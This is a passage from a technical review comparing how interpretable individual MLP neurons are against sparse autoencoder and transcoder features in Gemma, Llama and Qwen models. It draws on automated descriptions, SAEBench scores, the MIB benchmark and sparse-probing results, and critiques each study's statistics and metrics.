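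The result depended on how they chose the ten excerpts. When they took the ten strongest from a sample of 10 million tokens, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features. When they sorted a unit's excerpts by strength, divided them into ten equal groups and drew one from each, neurons fell noticeably behind. The drop was larger when they kept more neurons per token, which lets in weaker activations. (With 500 trials, an accuracy near 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, so "about as well" leaves room for a small difference.)

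One would expect this pattern if a neuron responds strongly to one subject and weakly to many others. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 8 on 100 tokens about deadlines, and 3 on 100 tokens about each of nine other subjects. Its ten strongest excerpts are all about deadlines, but drawing one excerpt from each tenth of the range gives one about deadlines and nine about other subjects. The neuron therefore looks monosemantic in the first sample and badly polysemantic in the second.

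Learned features can also become harder to recognise as their activations weaken. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) sorts SAE features into five groups by how well a judge can recognise their activations. For the best group, the judge stays accurate from the strongest examples to the weakest, while accuracy drops more sharply for the other groups. Neurons therefore differ from learned features in degree and resemble the less interpretable ones.

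"Strong" here also refers to only ten excerpts from 10 million tokens, or one token in a million. In a follow-up experiment, Shabalin and Piotrowski took 50 random neurons from the same layer and collected up to 4,096 of each neuron's strongest activations in a sample of 1 million tokens, or about 0.4 per cent of the text. They divided these into 16 clusters according to which other neurons were active at the same time. Given an excerpt and two clusters from the same neuron, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the correct cluster 93 per cent of the time.

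High accuracy in this test does not prove that a neuron is polysemantic, because a judge could also tell apart two subtopics of one concept. Some individual neurons are clearer cases. For example, the positive side of neuron 5039 fires on "transparent", "visible" and "display", which are related in meaning, but also on "red" and "redirect". With top-k thresholding at k = 64, the average sign-split neuron in this layer stays active on about 0.3 per cent of tokens. The mixed clusters therefore lie mostly within the range that thresholding keeps, so top-k alone does not make neurons monosemantic.

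The sort eval partly explains the earlier gap. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues sampled from the whole activation range, where neurons do worst, so their low scores and the good results from the strongest excerpts can both be correct. Shabalin and Piotrowski present their findings as an explanation of the gap and do not say they have closed it.

The explanation is still incomplete because neither study scored written descriptions of neurons on strong activations alone. The sort eval is easier in one respect, because a judge who sees ten excerpts can learn several meanings of a unit at once, while an explainer has to fit them all into one short description. The sort eval also covered only one later layer of one model. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that neurons in early layers may be more polysemantic, so the match at the top of the range might not hold there.

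### Descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the research lab Transluce, is the most extensive attempt to describe neurons in Gemma or Llama. It covers all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and treats positive and negative activations separately, which makes more than 900,000 units. This cost about 4.6 cents per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for the whole model.

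Their procedure differs from the one above mainly in the number of attempts. For each sign of a neuron's activation, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 candidate descriptions, each based on 10 to 20 of the excerpts with the strongest activations. A fine-tuned Llama model then predicted activations from each candidate, and the researchers kept the candidate whose predictions correlated best with the true activations.

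A single attempt at describing a neuron can badly underestimate how well words can capture it. Choi and colleagues show five candidate descriptions for one neuron in the last layer, with scores of 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The weak descriptions refer to technical information or to the quality of something, while the best one refers to fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "CAB" in the words that activate the neuron. The neuron would have looked meaningless if only one of the four weaker descriptions had been generated. Features might also gain from repeated attempts, but a unit with an unusual pattern has more to gain than one with an obvious topic.

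A neuron's positive and negative activations often have related meanings. One neuron has its most negative activations on text about the Pacific Northwest, such as Portland and Puget Sound, and its most positive on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern sierra". Its overall subject might be "West and East", but an explainer given only a mixed list of places could easily miss the contrast.

On a hand-labelled subset, the automated descriptions had a mean score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by people. This doesn't establish that automated descriptions are better in general, because Choi and colleagues trained the scoring model on machine-written descriptions, and it might work better with that style. Still, a mean correlation of 0.61 is strong evidence that at least some of Llama's neurons have meanings that can be described, although the near-chance scores in the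 base model might suggest otherwise.

The two results differ for several reasons. Choi and colleagues described positive and negative activations separately, chose the best of 25 descriptions for each, and tested it on the 20 excerpts from held-out text with the strongest activations, plus five random ones. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues tested one description on the whole range of activations. It is not clear how much each difference contributes. Choi and colleagues also did not score SAE features with their method, so their work shows that neurons can be described fairly well at high activations, but not whether features would do better.

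The missing baseline can't come from another study either, because a score from one of these tests is informative only next to another score from the same test. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose report a simulation score of 0.44 for skip transcoders in Llama 3.2 1B, lower than Transluce's 0.61 for neurons, but they drew their activating examples from all ten parts of the activation range, which makes prediction harder. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), which argues for features over neurons in Gemma 2, uses a different test, in which GPT-4o-mini reads three strongly activating examples of a feature and predicts its activations on six more, three strongly activating and three random.

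Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions leave out weaker activations. They found that neurons with a large influence on a particular answer were sometimes active at levels below the range the descriptions cover. A researcher interpreting a circuit could therefore read an accurate description of such a neuron's strongest activations and draw the wrong conclusion about its role in that answer.

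### Several descriptions for one neuron

Since the Transluce release, some researchers have stopped requiring a single description per unit. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), each unit can have a set of descriptions, along with a score for how polysemantic it is. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats the text that activates a neuron as a mixture of K groups, D_1 to D_K, with one concept behind each. It then looks for the best description of each group separately:

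E_k* = argmax_E Score(E, D_k)

Here E ranges over possible descriptions, and Score measures how well a description fits the text in group k. For the earlier example neuron with five meanings, five such descriptions could raise detection accuracy from 0.60 to nearly 1.

This approach suits what Shabalin and Piotrowski found inside individual neurons, but it makes scores easier to inflate, because almost any collection of text can be described if it is split into enough groups. A fair comparison would give features the same number of descriptions, or penalize each unit for every description it needs. A neuron that needs five descriptions is also less convenient than a feature that needs one, even if both have the same accuracy, because someone reading a circuit has to work out which of the five applies.

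Progress on prompts has been less clear. Choi and colleagues found that explainers did better with marked tokens than with a list of tokens and activations, and better with one worked example than with several. According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), a broader study of prompts for SAE features sometimes contradicted these findings. A larger explainer helps up to a point. For SAE features in Gemma 2 9B, fuzzing scores rose from 0.70 with Llama 3.1 8B as the explainer to 0.76 with the 70B model, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers both scored 0.75. These limits might differ for neurons, whose patterns are harder to spot.

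A unit's meaning can also be clear from its effects on the model's output. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues found a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. The text that activates it has no simple description, and the feature's detection score was only 0.6. They therefore proposed an intervention score, for which they amplify a feature while the model generates text and measure how much this raises the probability that a scorer assigns to the description, given that text. Many features that scored poorly on activating text had good intervention scores.

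They applied it to SAE features and random directions but not to neurons. Neurons also have an output direction, the down column, which can be easy to read. For example, neuron 7312 in layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B fires most strongly on "apologies", and its output promotes "apologize" and "apology". A neuron with a detection score near 0.6 may have a similarly clear effect that tests based on activating text cannot detect.

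### Do the scores favour units that rarely fire?

Features could score well partly because they are narrow. When a unit fires on one token in several thousand, a random snippet in which it doesn't fire is unlikely to contain anything similar to what it fires on. Suppose a feature fires on "bank" only when the word means a riverbank. The description "the word bank" is too broad, but it would score well because few of the inactive snippets would mention a bank of any kind.

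Paulo, Mallen and colleagues note that most features fire on less than 0.1 per cent of their text, and that testing a description on random inactive snippets cannot show whether a feature responds to a word in general or only in a certain context. They suggest using text that activates features with similar directions instead. They also cite earlier work in which a significant share of descriptions could not tell such features apart. High scores therefore show that a description has roughly the right subject, but not that it is exact.

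Their figures allow a rough check of how much rarity contributes to the gap in Gemma 2 9B. Each MLP layer has 14,336 neurons, so with the top 32 kept, the average neuron is active on 0.22 per cent of tokens. The SAEs with 16,384 features have about 35 active per token in most layers of the residual stream, so the average feature is also active on about 0.2 per cent of tokens. The features still score 11 points higher than the neurons on both fuzzing and detection, even though their average rates are nearly equal.

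Comparisons within each kind of unit also seem to show that rarer firing accounts for only a few points of the gap. Features in the wider SAE fire about six times less often than those in the narrower one and score three to four points higher. Neurons fire eight times less often with k = 32 than with k = 256 and score two to three points higher. Even some of these small gains may come from better units rather than rarer firing. However, equal averages can hide large differences between individual units.

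The test also favours narrow features because it leaves out many that rarely fire. The pipeline needs about 140 snippets in which a unit fires, 40 for the explainer and 100 for the scorer. In the wider Gemma SAE, 30 per cent of features fired on no more than 200 of the 10 million tokens, and 15 per cent never fired, so many of these features cannot be scored and the median excludes them. The short contexts in that experiment are part of the cause, since only 5 per cent of features never fired when contexts were as long as those in the SAE's training.

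Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, transcoder features that closely match a neuron typically fire about a third as often as the neuron, on a subset of the text that activates it. Such a feature points in almost the same direction as the neuron but could be easier to describe because it ignores many of the neuron's weaker activations. Raising each neuron's threshold until it fired as rarely as its matching feature, then scoring both with the same pipeline, would separate the benefit of a higher threshold from that of a better direction.

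## How do neurons score on a benchmark made for sparse autoencoders?

A researcher might want a unit to have a good written description, to detect a concept in new text, and to alter the model's behaviour predictably when changed. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) collected tests of these properties into a standard suite for comparing SAEs. Ye and colleagues ran the same suite on the neurons of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In their NeurIPS summary, they call the improvement from learned features "observable but minimal".

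### Reading an MLP layer as keys and values

One can think of an MLP layer as a memory of key-value pairs. A neuron's input weights are its key, and its down column d_i is its value. The layer compares its input vector with every key to get the activations a_i, then sums the values weighted by those activations. In a gated MLP, the gate row and the up row together act as the key.

SAEBench needs only two functions from a dictionary, "encode" and "decode". Ye and colleagues therefore wrote a wrapper in which "encode" runs the MLP layer as far as the neuron activations and "decode" runs the rest, including Gemma's final normalisation. The benchmark can then treat the layer like an SAE.

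Ye and colleagues tested every layer of each model. They published only plots for Gemma 2 9B, but also tabulated the results for a middle layer of the other two models. They used the narrow MLP-output SAEs from Gemma Scope (16,384 features) and Llama Scope (32,768). As a control, they also scored the neurons of a model with random weights.

The main metrics work as follows:

- Explained variance is 1 minus the FVU.
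- Absorption measures how often a unit for a general concept stays weak or silent because more specific units have taken over part of its job.
- Sparse probing picks the few units whose average activations differ most between texts with and without a concept, then trains a simple classifier on them. The main results use five units.
- Automated interpretability is a version of the detection test, with a different mix of texts.
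- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to mix up two properties, such as profession and gender. It removes the 20 units most closely tied to the unwanted property and measures how far the classifier recovers.
- RAVEL edits what the model treats as true of a city or person, for example by copying unit values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". Causality is the share of edits that change the intended attribute, such as the country. Isolation is the share that leave other attributes, such as the language, unchanged.

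These are the scores for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, with the spread that Ye and colleagues report:

| Metric | SAE | Transcoder | Neurons | Top-10 neurons | Random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1.000 | 0.160 | 1.000 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 ± 0.173 | 0.025 ± 0.116 | 0.000 ± 0.001 | 0.000 ± 0.001 | 0.007 ± 0.013 |
| Sparse probing | 0.846 ± 0.161 | 0.854 ± 0.149 | 0.827 ± 0.158 | 0.768 ± 0.168 | 0.798 ± 0.067 |
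| Automated interpretability | 0.782 ± 0.274 | 0.790 ± 0.270 | 0.710 ± 0.246 | 0.772 ± 0.276 | 0.679 ± 0.248 |
| SCR | 0.170 ± 0.191 | 0.104 ± 0.178 | 0.041 ± 0.094 | 0.045 ± 0.105 | 0.004 ± 0.022 |
| RAVEL isolation | 0.985 ± 0.027 | 0.940 ± 0.040 | 0.952 ± 0.035 | 0.943 ± 0.039 | – |
| RAVEL causality | 0.002 ± 0.006 | 0.010 ± 0.017 | 0.012 ± 0.021 | 0.009 ± 0.015 | – |

And for layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B:

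| Metric | SAE | Neurons | Top-10 neurons | Random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.594 | 1.000 | 0.238 | 1.000 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.097 ± 0.332 | 0.000 ± 0.001 | 0.000 ± 0.001 | 0.002 ± 0.006 |
| Sparse probing | 0.879 ± 0.123 | 0.876 ± 0.098 | 0.832 ± 0.150 | 0.837 ± 0.084 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.817 ± 0.272 | 0.751 ± 0.248 | 0.807 ± 0.267 | 0.656 ± 0.237 |
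| SCR | 0.219 ± 0.323 | 0.048 ± 0.070 | 0.030 ± 0.045 | 0.053 ± 0.239 |
| RAVEL isolation | 0.993 ± 0.016 | 0.955 ± 0.044 | 0.954 ± 0.044 | – |
| RAVEL causality | 0.002 ± 0.007 | 0.007 ± 0.012 | 0.006 ± 0.011 | – |

Untreated neurons explain all of the variance by definition, because they are the layer itself.

### Are the differences real?

Most of the differences are much smaller than the spreads, which Ye and colleagues take as a sign that the methods perform similarly. But the spreads seem to show how much individual units vary, not how uncertain the averages are. Ye and colleagues describe each spread as two standard errors, which would make the standard error of the SAE's interpretability score in Gemma 0.137. Accuracies between 0 and 1 that average 0.78 have a standard deviation of at most about 0.41, so a standard error that large would require about ten features or fewer. SAEBench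 scores 1,000 by default. If 0.137 is instead the standard deviation across 1,000 features, the standard error is only about 0.004.

A direct measurement gives the same figure. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran SAEBench five times with different random seeds on one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, and the interpretability score had a standard deviation of 0.004. Chanin calculates that the scores from two single runs must differ by at least 0.016 on this metric, or 0.012 on sparse probing with five units, for the difference to be reliable. These thresholds apply only roughly here because the SAE tested was a wider one for the residual stream.

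By this standard, several of the differences are real. On automated interpretability, untreated neurons trail SAE features by about 0.07 in both models, while top-10 neurons trail by only 0.01, which is within the noise. On sparse probing, untreated neurons do better than top-10 neurons. They trail SAE features by 0.019 in Gemma and match them in Llama, while top-10 neurons trail by 0.078 in Gemma and 0.047 in Llama.

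Neurons come close to the SAE on each metric, but they need different preparation for different metrics. Untreated neurons detect concepts well but are harder to describe, while top-10 neurons are easy to describe but lose some concept detection and most of the layer's output. Ye and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied k. The SAE, with about 100 active features per token, scores well on all three at once. Choosing the better neuron variant for each metric therefore makes neurons look stronger than any single variant is.

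### Why the gap in descriptions is smaller here

In Llama 3.1 8B, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues found a 26-point gap in detection scores between SAE features and the top 32 neurons. Ye and colleagues found a one-point gap for the top ten neurons.

Part of the difference comes from the mix of texts in the test. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues used equal numbers of active and inactive texts, while SAEBench uses ten random texts and four active ones for each unit. Suppose a judge correctly rejects all the inactive texts and recognises a fraction r of the active ones. The two accuracies are then

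balanced test: (1 + r) / 2

SAEBench: (10 + 4r) / 14

An improvement in r from 0.2 to 0.7 adds 25 points to the first score but only 14 to the second. By this arithmetic, a gap of 26 points would shrink to about 15 on SAEBench even if nothing else changed. A judge who rejected every text would also score 0.71, the same as untreated neurons in Gemma. (Ye and colleagues describe their test sets as having only two active texts out of 14. That would compress the scale further and give this judge 0.86, higher than any score in the tables.)

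How SAEBench chooses the active texts probably explains much of the rest. Two of the four active texts contain the unit's strongest activations, and the benchmark samples the other two with probability proportional to activation strength. SAEBench therefore tests neurons mostly at high activations, where they are clearest.

Other differences in Ye and colleagues' version also favour neurons. They kept only 10 neurons per token, and each description had to cover only a neuron's positive activations. Their Llama SAE had 32,768 features, compared with 262,144 in the earlier study, and Karvonen and colleagues found that wider SAEs generally get higher interpretability scores.

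Karvonen and colleagues also ran this test on neurons, as a baseline for the Gemma Scope SAEs, and found the SAEs significantly more interpretable. This is consistent with Ye and colleagues, who also found that neurons scored clearly lower without top-k thresholding. The near tie appears only with thresholding, which Karvonen and colleagues do not mention using.

### How well does a random model score?

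Most of the sparse probing score requires no training, since a model with random weights scores 0.798 in Gemma's architecture and 0.837 in Llama's. Even random neurons respond differently to different words, and the test averages activations over a whole text, so a classifier can pick up differences in vocabulary. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may learn such unintended signals.

The margin above the random model is therefore more informative than the raw score:

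| Margin above the random model | SAE | Neurons | Top-10 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, sparse probing | 0.048 | 0.029 | −0.030 |
| Gemma 2 2B, automated interpretability | 0.103 | 0.031 | 0.093 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sparse probing | 0.042 | 0.039 | −0.005 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, automated interpretability | 0.161 | 0.095 | 0.151 |

In Gemma, the margin of untreated neurons on automated interpretability is less than a third of the SAE's, although the raw scores are close (0.71 for the neurons and 0.78 for the SAE). In Llama, it is a bit more than half of the SAE's.

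The comparison is less clear for top-10 neurons, because Ye and colleagues did not apply top-k to the random model. Top-k might also make random neurons easier to describe, for instance by making each one fire on only a few words. Karvonen and colleagues found something similar in Pythia-1B, where an SAE trained on the real model had only slightly higher interpretability scores than one trained on a random copy. Some of the rise from 0.710 to 0.772 with top-k in Gemma could therefore come from sparsity alone. Applying top-k to the random model would settle this.

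SAE scores are also weak evidence of good features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some parts held at or near random values. One version fixed the decoder directions at their random starting points, and another required them to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those starting points. These restricted SAEs nearly matched normal ones on automated interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 and 0.72) and RAVEL (0.73 and 0.72). If an SAE can get such scores without freely learning its directions, then matching an SAE's score is not a very demanding test for neurons. A tie could mean that neurons are good units, or that the metrics don't separate good units from mediocre ones.

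### Zero absorption

Neurons appear to do best on absorption, which occurs when one concept implies another. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "snake". The second implies the first, so the SAE can use one fewer active feature by leaving the S feature inactive on "snake". To someone relying on the S feature, it would then seem to miss certain words for no obvious reason.

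To measure this, SAEBench trains a linear probe for each first letter, which gives a direction in the model's activations, and uses sparse probing to find the main units for that letter. For tokens where the main units do not account for the whole signal, the score is

absorption = A / (A + M)

where M is the main units' contribution along the probe direction and A is the contribution of other units. If the S feature contributes 2 and the "snake" feature contributes 3, the absorption on that token is 0.6.

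Ye and colleagues interpret the neurons' score of 0.000 as a sign that neurons are less redundant than features. But a unit can only lose part of a concept that it represents, so the score could also be zero because no single neuron represents "starts with S". The random model also scores close to zero, far better than either SAE, although it has learned nothing about spelling. For this reason, Karvonen and colleagues consider the metric inapplicable to random models.

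The zeros are also hard to reconcile with the published formula. SAEBench's default settings count every unit outside the main group that pushes towards the letter as absorbing, so the score should be close to 1 if hundreds of neurons each carried a small part of the concept. Ye and colleagues may have used a stricter version that counts only tokens where the main units have zero activation, which almost never happens with untreated neurons. The wrapper could also be responsible. SAEBench is designed for dictionaries that reconstruct their input vector, but an MLP layer takes in one vector and outputs a different one, so a probe direction from the input may have little relation to the neurons' output directions. Until the cause is known, the zeros are not good evidence for neurons.

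### Removing and editing units

Features have their largest relative advantage on SCR, where the SAE scores about four times as high as untreated neurons in Gemma and Llama. This would be expected if information about gender is spread over more neurons than features. Removing 20 features would then remove much of the signal, while removing 20 neurons would leave most of it in the remaining neurons.

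However, SCR is a poor basis for this conclusion. Ye and colleagues found that SCR scores could range from below 0.1 to above 0.4 depending on how many units they removed. They advise caution with both SCR and a related metric, targeted probe perturbation. Chanin tested the two metrics on artificial data with known features. With ten units removed, a perfect dictionary had a lower SCR score than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. With 50 or more removed, better SAEs tended to score worse. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

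Ye and colleagues give more weight to RAVEL because its results are consistent across models. But in both tabulated layers, causality is at most 0.012 for every method, which means that the edits almost never changed the intended attribute. An edit with no effect leaves all the other attributes alone too, so isolation is bound to be high. The SAEs have the highest isolation and the lowest causality in both models, as one would expect if their edits simply did the least. (The table in the paper marks lower causality as better, although by the paper's own definition a higher score means more successful edits.)

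The task is possible, since Chanin reports a causality score of 0.676 for an SAE of the residual stream in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The scores probably differ because the edits are made in different places. The residual stream contains everything that earlier layers have added about Paris, while an edit to one MLP layer changes only that layer's contribution. RAVEL might be more informative about neurons if researchers edited several MLP layers at once.

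Location may also explain why isolation rises in later layers. By those layers, the model may already have copied the relevant information to other tokens, in which case an edit at the city's name would have little effect on anything. Ye and colleagues instead suggest that later MLP layers hold more meaningful features.

### A blind test with one rater

Ye and colleagues also had a person judge 50 random units each from the neurons, the top-10 neurons, the SAE and the transcoder in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. The rater, a co-author of the paper, saw the ten texts that activated each unit most strongly, in shuffled order and without knowing the source.

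The rater called a unit superficial if it responded to a surface pattern such as a particular word, and conceptual if it responded to a broader idea. For example, one neuron fired on the word "now" and another on text about the coast.

| Source | Superficial | Conceptual | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Top-10 neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

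Ye and colleagues emphasise that the number of conceptual units is nearly the same for all four sources. However, a unit that fires on one word is still easy to describe and could be useful in a circuit. If both kinds count, 27 of the 50 transcoder features have a clear pattern, compared with 18 top-10 neurons, 15 SAE features and 14 untreated neurons. With samples this size, the transcoder's lead over top-10 neurons could be due to chance, but its lead over untreated neurons probably isn't.

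The SAE result is more favourable to neurons, because SAE features did no better than neurons even by this broader count. But the standard was evidently stricter than in Dunefsky and colleagues' blind test, where 38 of 50 SAE features passed. A second rater would help show how much the counts depend on one person's threshold.

The rater then tried to guess which of four sources each unit came from, so random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The rater identified 86 per cent of untreated neurons, mainly because their activations were small and varied widely. It identified only 28 per cent of top-10 neurons, 18 per cent of transcoder features and 13 per cent of SAE features. After thresholding, neurons looked much like learned features to this rater, at least in the texts that activated them most strongly.

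### "Neurons" in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Another benchmark, *MIB*, seems to support neurons more strongly. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used it to test how well different units capture the intermediate variables in a model's reasoning, and concluded that SAE features are no better than neurons.

In multiple-choice questions, for example, the hypothesis is that the model first works out the position of the correct answer and then looks up its letter. To test whether a set of units stores the position, the benchmark runs the model on a second question, copies the values of those units into the first run, and checks whether the answer changes as the hypothesis predicts. The score is the percentage of question pairs in which this happens. A training procedure chooses which units to copy, either from the raw coordinates of a vector or from the features of a Gemma Scope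 or Llama Scope SAE.

There are 16 comparisons between raw coordinates and SAE features, covering four tasks in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The raw coordinates score higher on average across layers in all 16, by 1 to 14 points. For the position of the answer in a set of school science questions, they score 63 in Gemma and 69 in Llama, compared with 54 and 55 for SAE features.

Mueller and colleagues, however, use "neuron" to mean a single dimension of any hidden vector, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. In these tests the vector is the residual stream, which, unlike an MLP's hidden layer, has no privileged basis. The benchmark therefore provides no direct evidence about MLP neurons and is not a second confirmation of Ye and colleagues' result.

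The result does provide evidence about SAEs, since their features failed to beat even coordinates that nobody expects to be meaningful. It doesn't show that the coordinates are interpretable, because the training procedure can select as many as it needs, and a large group can carry a variable even if no member means anything alone. When only a few units are allowed, SAEs do better. Karvonen and colleagues report that probes on a few residual-stream coordinates in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B scored 0.65, and every SAE they tested scored significantly higher.

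Neither kind of unit did best on this task. Directions that Mueller and colleagues trained for each variable beat the raw coordinates in 15 of the 16 comparisons. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), later entries to the benchmark improved substantially by using nonlinear methods to find the variables.

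## Can one neuron detect a given concept as well as one learned feature?

If a layer has a unit for a concept, that unit's activation should separate text that contains the concept from text that doesn't. Sparse probing tests this by finding the few units that best separate labelled examples of the two. On SAEBench, SAE features did as well as neurons or slightly better. Neurons did clearly better on a larger set of tasks, but features did much better on a test with two-word phrases.

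### How sparse probing works

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Some are simple, such as whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room" or whether a named athlete plays basketball. Others are harder, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on every example and record each unit's activation z_i at the last token.
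2. Rank the units on the training examples by D_i = |mean of z_i over positives − mean of z_i over negatives|.
3. Keep the k units with the largest D_i and fit a logistic regression to them, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.
4. Measure the AUC on test examples.

AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. With k = 1, the regression can only rescale or reverse the unit's activation, so the AUC measures how well that one unit ranks the examples.

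The ranking can miss the best unit because it ignores how much activations vary. Suppose one neuron's averages differ by 2 with a standard deviation of 10, and another's differ by 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first ranks higher, but if the activations are normally distributed, its AUC is 0.56, compared with 0.92 for the second. A score at k = 1 is therefore closer to a lower limit on how well the best single unit can detect the concept.

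### Neurons win on the 113 tasks

Shabalin and Piotrowski ran these tasks on nine pairs of models and transcoders, with each neuron split by sign. Neurons had the higher average AUC in all nine pairs, whether the probe used k = 1, 4 or 16 units. The table shows the six Gemma and Llama pairs, with the neurons' score first. A win means an AUC lead of more than 0.005 at k = 1.

| Model | Transcoder features per layer | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | Tasks won by neurons / features |
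|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32,768 | 0.883 / 0.843 | 0.908 / 0.888 | 0.925 / 0.911 | 79 / 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,072 | 0.883 / 0.839 | 0.908 / 0.886 | 0.925 / 0.910 | 80 / 15 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 0.861 / 0.817 | 0.888 / 0.863 | 0.906 / 0.887 | 83 / 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 0.872 / 0.802 | 0.897 / 0.854 | 0.913 / 0.882 | 87 / 8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16,384 | 0.855 / 0.811 | 0.881 / 0.858 | 0.902 / 0.879 | 82 / 12 |
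| Gemma 3 4B | 262,144 | 0.877 / 0.849 | 0.899 / 0.888 | 0.919 / 0.907 | 70 / 18 |

The gap is widest with one unit (k = 1), and most of the narrowing happens by k = 4. The three Qwen 3 pairs show the same pattern, with gaps of about 0.05 at k = 1. Having more candidates does not explain the neurons' lead. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the transcoder has seven times as many features as the layer has sign-split neurons.

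These figures come from the paper's table for sign-split neurons. A second table, for what the paper calls dense neurons, has lower scores at k = 1:

| Model | Sign-split table | Gap | Dense table | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 / 0.843 | 0.040 | 0.856 / 0.845 | 0.011 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.861 / 0.817 | 0.044 | 0.847 / 0.802 | 0.045 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.872 / 0.802 | 0.070 | 0.851 / 0.780 | 0.071 |
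| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 / 0.849 | 0.028 | 0.854 / 0.832 | 0.022 |

Sign-splitting can't explain the whole difference, because most of the transcoder scores changed too, and transcoder features have no sign to split. Some other part of the procedure must have differed between the two sets of runs. The gap is nearly the same in both tables except for Llama 3.1 8B, where the neurons' lead falls to 0.011. That lead is therefore less certain than it seems from the 79 wins.

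The choice of layer also inflates the scores. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested every layer and reported, for each task, the one with the highest AUC on the test data. With 300 test examples, an AUC near 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.02. If the errors at 30 layers were independent, picking the best layer would add about 0.04 to the score even if all the layers were equally good. The true effect is smaller because they tested every layer on the same examples. Picking the best layer also raises the scores of both neurons and features, so it probably doesn't explain a lead on so many tasks. But Kantamneni and colleagues warn that choosing probes by test AUC can make a method look better than it is, and they chose theirs on separate validation data.

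### Why features might lose

The result is likely because features are inactive on most text. Suppose a feature fires on 60 per cent of positive examples and never on negative ones. The other 40 per cent of positives tie with the negatives at zero, and a tie counts as half, so the AUC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. A neuron that is active to some degree on every example, with an average activation 1.5 standard deviations higher on positives than on negatives, has an AUC of about 0.86. The neuron scores higher even though the feature has no false positives and would be more useful to someone reading a circuit.

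Two other results fit this explanation. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs with more active features per token made better probes, while the width of the SAE mattered little. Ye and colleagues found that neurons did worse at sparse probing when only ten stayed active per token. It is unclear how far this advantage applies to Shabalin and Piotrowski's main comparison, because their text describes the neurons as thresholded with top-k, but their account of the method mentions only the split by sign.

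Where activation is measured may also matter. SAEBench averages each unit's activation over the whole text, so a feature can contribute by firing anywhere in it. In the 113 tasks, a feature contributes only if it is active at the last token. This would help explain why features do relatively better on SAEBench, although that test also used a single middle layer and five units.

Neither neurons nor learned features are necessarily the best tool for classification. Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B with ordinary methods, such as logistic regression on the whole activation vector. When they used validation data to choose between the SAE probes and the ordinary methods, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes also failed to help when training data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.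 The reason to use a single-unit probe is to find out whether a concept has a unit of its own.

### Features win on two-word phrases

Transcoders beat neurons on only a few tasks, and these were consistently about two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore built a larger test from phrases such as "social security", "prime factors" and "public health". From a billion tokens of web text, they kept phrases that appeared at least 3,000 times and had enough negative examples. They then selected the 1,500 whose words occurred together most often relative to chance.

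The negative examples are deliberately difficult. For "social security", half contain "security" after another word, as in "national security", and half contain "social" before another word, as in "social media". A unit has to respond to the two words together to separate all the negative examples from the positive examples.

This table gives the range of average AUCs across the first six layers of each model, the only layers tested. The last column shows how often the best single unit for a phrase had that phrase in its most strongly activating example from general web text.

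| Model and units | AUC, one unit | AUC, eight units | Phrase in top example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.854–0.891 | 0.982–0.991 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, Gemma Scope 2 transcoder | 0.964–0.988 | 0.988–0.996 | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.946–0.960 | 0.990–0.995 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, transcoder | 0.977–0.992 | 0.996–0.999 | 21.7% |

Features have a higher AUC than neurons at every layer, but with eight units the difference is less than 0.015. The difference is far larger in the last column, where about three quarters of the Gemma Scope 2 features chosen for a phrase fire most strongly on that phrase and none of the chosen Gemma neurons do.

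### How a neuron can score well without representing the phrase

Because the two kinds of negative example are equally common, the AUC is the average of two simpler ones:

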